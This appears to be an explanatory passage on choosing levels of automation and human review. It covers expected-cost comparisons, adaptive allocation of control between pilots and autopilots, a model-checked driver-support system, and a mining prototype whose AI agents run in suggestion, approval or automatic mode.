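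Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected costs for a related choice, which is whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. Their method requires the rates of missed failures and false alarms for both, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability of a failure. Here is an invented example in which a missed fault costs $50,000 and a false alarm costs $500:

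| Detector | Faults missed | False alarms on healthy flights | Average cost per flight if 1 in 1,000 has a fault | Average cost per flight if 1 in 10,000 has a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 5% | 1% | $7.50 | $5.25 |
| Mechanic | 20% | 0.1% | $10.50 | $1.50 |

The machine is the better choice when faults are more common, because it misses fewer of them. When faults are rarer, the harm from its false alarms outweighs the benefit of the faults it catches, so the mechanic is better. The better choice changes even though the abilities of the machine and the mechanic stay the same, so comparing those abilities, as in Fitts's list, isn't enough to choose between them.

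### When expected cost can't decide

Expected cost is a reasonably good basis for choosing how much to automate valve ordering, because errors are fairly common, the cost of each is limited, and the airline can learn from them. None of these conditions holds for a decision that could destroy an aircraft.

A certain loss of $200 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $200 million have the same average cost, E. An airline might accept losing $200 every day but not survive losing $200 million. If people could die, E also has to include a price for their lives, and the people at risk may not accept that a large enough saving justifies the danger.

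The probabilities are also too uncertain. If a computer makes no errors in 1,000 recommendations, the airline can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 0.3%. If an error could cost $500 million, the expected cost of acting automatically could be anything from almost nothing to $1.5 million per recommendation. Worse still, the estimate leaves out errors that nobody has thought of.

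The average value of d can also be misleading. A reviewer might catch 19 out of 20 errors but miss the only one that could cause a crash, perhaps because the same faulty sensor supplies both the computer's advice and the reviewer's display. Review would then appear very worthwhile in the calculation, even though it gave no protection against the worst outcome.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value. For catastrophic errors, designers can sensibly set a maximum acceptable probability for the worst outcome, as aircraft certification does, and reject any design that has not been shown to stay within it. They can then compare the costs of the remaining designs. Where unknown errors are a serious concern, the machine should have only as much authority as the task requires, and people should be able to reverse its actions. Limits on how far MCAS could move the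 stabiliser would have helped even if nobody had foreseen a misaligned sensor.

Requiring approval isn't always the safe choice for these tasks. If the reviewer can't detect the dangerous errors, the designer needs to add an independent check or leave the function out.

### Fixed levels and levels that change

So far each stage has had a single fixed level of automation, but a level that suits a quiet shift may not suit an emergency. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's unexpected problems to designers fixing its type and level in advance.

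Inagaki uses an airliner's navigation to show why control may need to shift between people and automation during a task. Pilots usually control both the sideways and vertical path during take-off. They may hand over the vertical path in the climb and often hand over both in the cruise, then take one or both back for the descent. Assigning each function permanently would be impractical, because pilots would have to control it by hand for the whole flight or never control it themselves.

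He distinguishes sharing control, in which a person and a computer work on a function at the same time, from trading it, in which one takes over from the other. Power steering shares control with the driver. An autopilot and a pilot trade it. With trading, somebody has to decide when the change happens:

| What changes the level | Example | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | A pilot switches on the autopilot | The person knows about the change and keeps authority | May be too busy to make the change when it would help most |
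| The machine | A computer takes over routine work when it estimates that the operator is overloaded | Can help without waiting for a request | May misjudge the operator, who may not notice the change |
| The situation | An aircraft delays its engine-fire bell until it has climbed to a set height | People can learn the rule in advance | The rule may not suit an unusual case |

A change in the level of automation isn't necessarily an improvement, so fixed levels can't fully explain automation's problems. In one of Inagaki's examples, strong winds force a crew to use a different runway, which lacks the equipment for an automatic landing. The pilots must fly by hand over mountains, under time pressure, when they would most like the automation's help. Inagaki calls automation adaptive only if it follows criteria for changing the division of work, such as the operator's workload or performance.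 On Air France 447, too, control passed to the pilots because the computers lacked reliable data, not because the pilots were ready for it.

The review calculation shows where adaptive automation could help. Suppose a mechanic catches half the computer's errors when things are quiet but only a tenth when they are busy, and half the recommendations arrive at each time. Compared with automatic action, reviewing everything saves an average of $375.50 per recommendation, and reviewing only at quiet times saves slightly more, $387.75. But a busy mechanic's time may be worth more, because other jobs are waiting. If each busy review costs $600 instead of $200, reviewing everything saves only $175.50, so reviewing only at quiet times saves an extra $212.25 per recommendation, mostly by freeing the mechanic for other work.

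Confusion about whether the computer is acting by itself or waiting for approval could easily cancel the gain. If the mechanic thinks it is waiting when it is acting, a wrong order may go out unchecked, and if the mechanic makes the opposite mistake, nobody orders the part. One additional $100,000 error in every 400 recommendations would cost an average of $250 per recommendation, which is more than the gain.

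Inagaki notes that operators may be unsure whether they or the automation are responsible for a function even when the allocation is fixed. If the allocation changes, an operator can know the rules and still be wrong about whether the automation is currently in control. The system should therefore announce each change, display the current allocation, and have the operator acknowledge a takeover when there is time.

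The level of automation shouldn't change too often. As Larwood and colleagues note, a light that is green above 50% and red below 50% will switch back and forth if the measurement hovers around 50%. Engineers can prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for switching on and off. For example, a computer might take over routine work when an operator's estimated workload rises above 80% of capacity and offer it back only when the workload falls below 50%.

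Giving the computer authority to make the change is more controversial. Inagaki says it may conflict with the principle that people should have final authority, and argues that resolving the problem requires mathematical models, simulations and experiments as well as discussion. Whether the computer should have this authority probably depends on the time available, as it does for a single action. A computer that intervenes only when a driver is about to crash has less authority than one that intervenes whenever its sensors suggest the driver is tired.

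### Testing a driver-support system by model

The driver-support system that Hajnorouzi and colleagues modelled follows the narrower rule. It changes between three modes according to the gap between two cars, measured in seconds, and the time left before a collision:

- **Nominal:** the driver's choice of acceleration stands.
- **Advisory:** the system prompts the driver to reconsider.
- **Intervention:** the system overrides the driver and brakes.

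To choose the system's actions, the researchers needed a model of the driver simple enough to analyse. Their software gave a detailed simulated driver many sequences of gaps, recorded its responses, and built a smaller model that reproduced the pattern. The software revised the smaller model whenever a test showed that the two differed. The final model had 13 states, each with a response to four possible gap sizes, making 52 transitions in all. A second program then searched for a strategy that would keep the car safe whatever the modelled driver and the other car did.

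It found one for a car following another along a single lane, with some error in the measured gap. At one recorded moment, the simulated driver chose to accelerate but the system braked. However, "safe" meant only that the following car stayed behind the leading one until it reached its destination. A car one metre behind would have met that condition, although the system's warning and braking rules were meant to keep longer gaps. At two moments in the published extract, the car also accelerated in nominal mode although the driver had chosen to slow down or keep a steady speed, which doesn't match the rule that the driver's choice stands.

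The case study tested a design that had all three modes. The researchers could find out whether braking was necessary by removing it and searching again for a strategy that used only warnings. The method's main attraction for choosing a level is that it could rule out an inadequate design before anyone builds it. A design that passed could still fail on the road, because a car can't observe a driver's mental state as fully as such methods often assume.

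### Suggestion, approval and automatic action in a mine

*Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) describes a prototype for the remote control centre of a mine. The prototype is running in a test environment at an operating site of the mining company Eramet. Dispatchers ask questions in ordinary language, such as why performance dropped last week. A language model divides each question among specialised AI agents that analyse production data, then combines their findings into an answer.

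The prototype has three modes. In suggestion mode, an agent proposes an action and the dispatcher decides. In approval mode, it acts once the dispatcher explicitly agrees. In automatic mode, it may take only actions that people have authorised in advance and can reverse. Staff can set the mode separately for each agent and type of situation, so the agent that analyses truck cycles could have more freedom than one that predicts the mine's production. Safety-critical and irreversible actions go to a person.

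The prototype follows much of the procedure above, but it doesn't yet enforce the separate checks against health, safety and environmental rules that Guerin and colleagues specified. If someone put a dangerous action in the automatic category by mistake, no independent safety rule would stop it.

The published results cover cost and speed. Between April and June 2026, the prototype was active on 31 days and used $19.63 worth of computing. Four sample questions cost between $0.28 and $0.42 each and took 70 to 130 seconds to answer. In any review, the dispatcher's time would probably cost more than the computing. The delay is acceptable for planning the next hour or two but far too long for stopping a truck, and the design leaves such fast control to conventional equipment.

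All four questions asked for analysis: two performance reviews, a five-week trend and a diagnosis of one machine. They therefore provide little evidence about what happens when an agent acts. The researchers state that they had no baseline and that nobody judged the answers against a set of correct ones. To use the review calculation to choose between approval and automatic mode, the mine needs the agents' error rate and a record of how often dispatchers catch errors and how often they reject good advice. Guerin and colleagues plan to have operations experts establish correct answers for a set of realistic mining problems, which would provide the error rate. To measure d and r, the mine would also need to give dispatchers a mixture of right and wrong recommendations and record which ones they accept.
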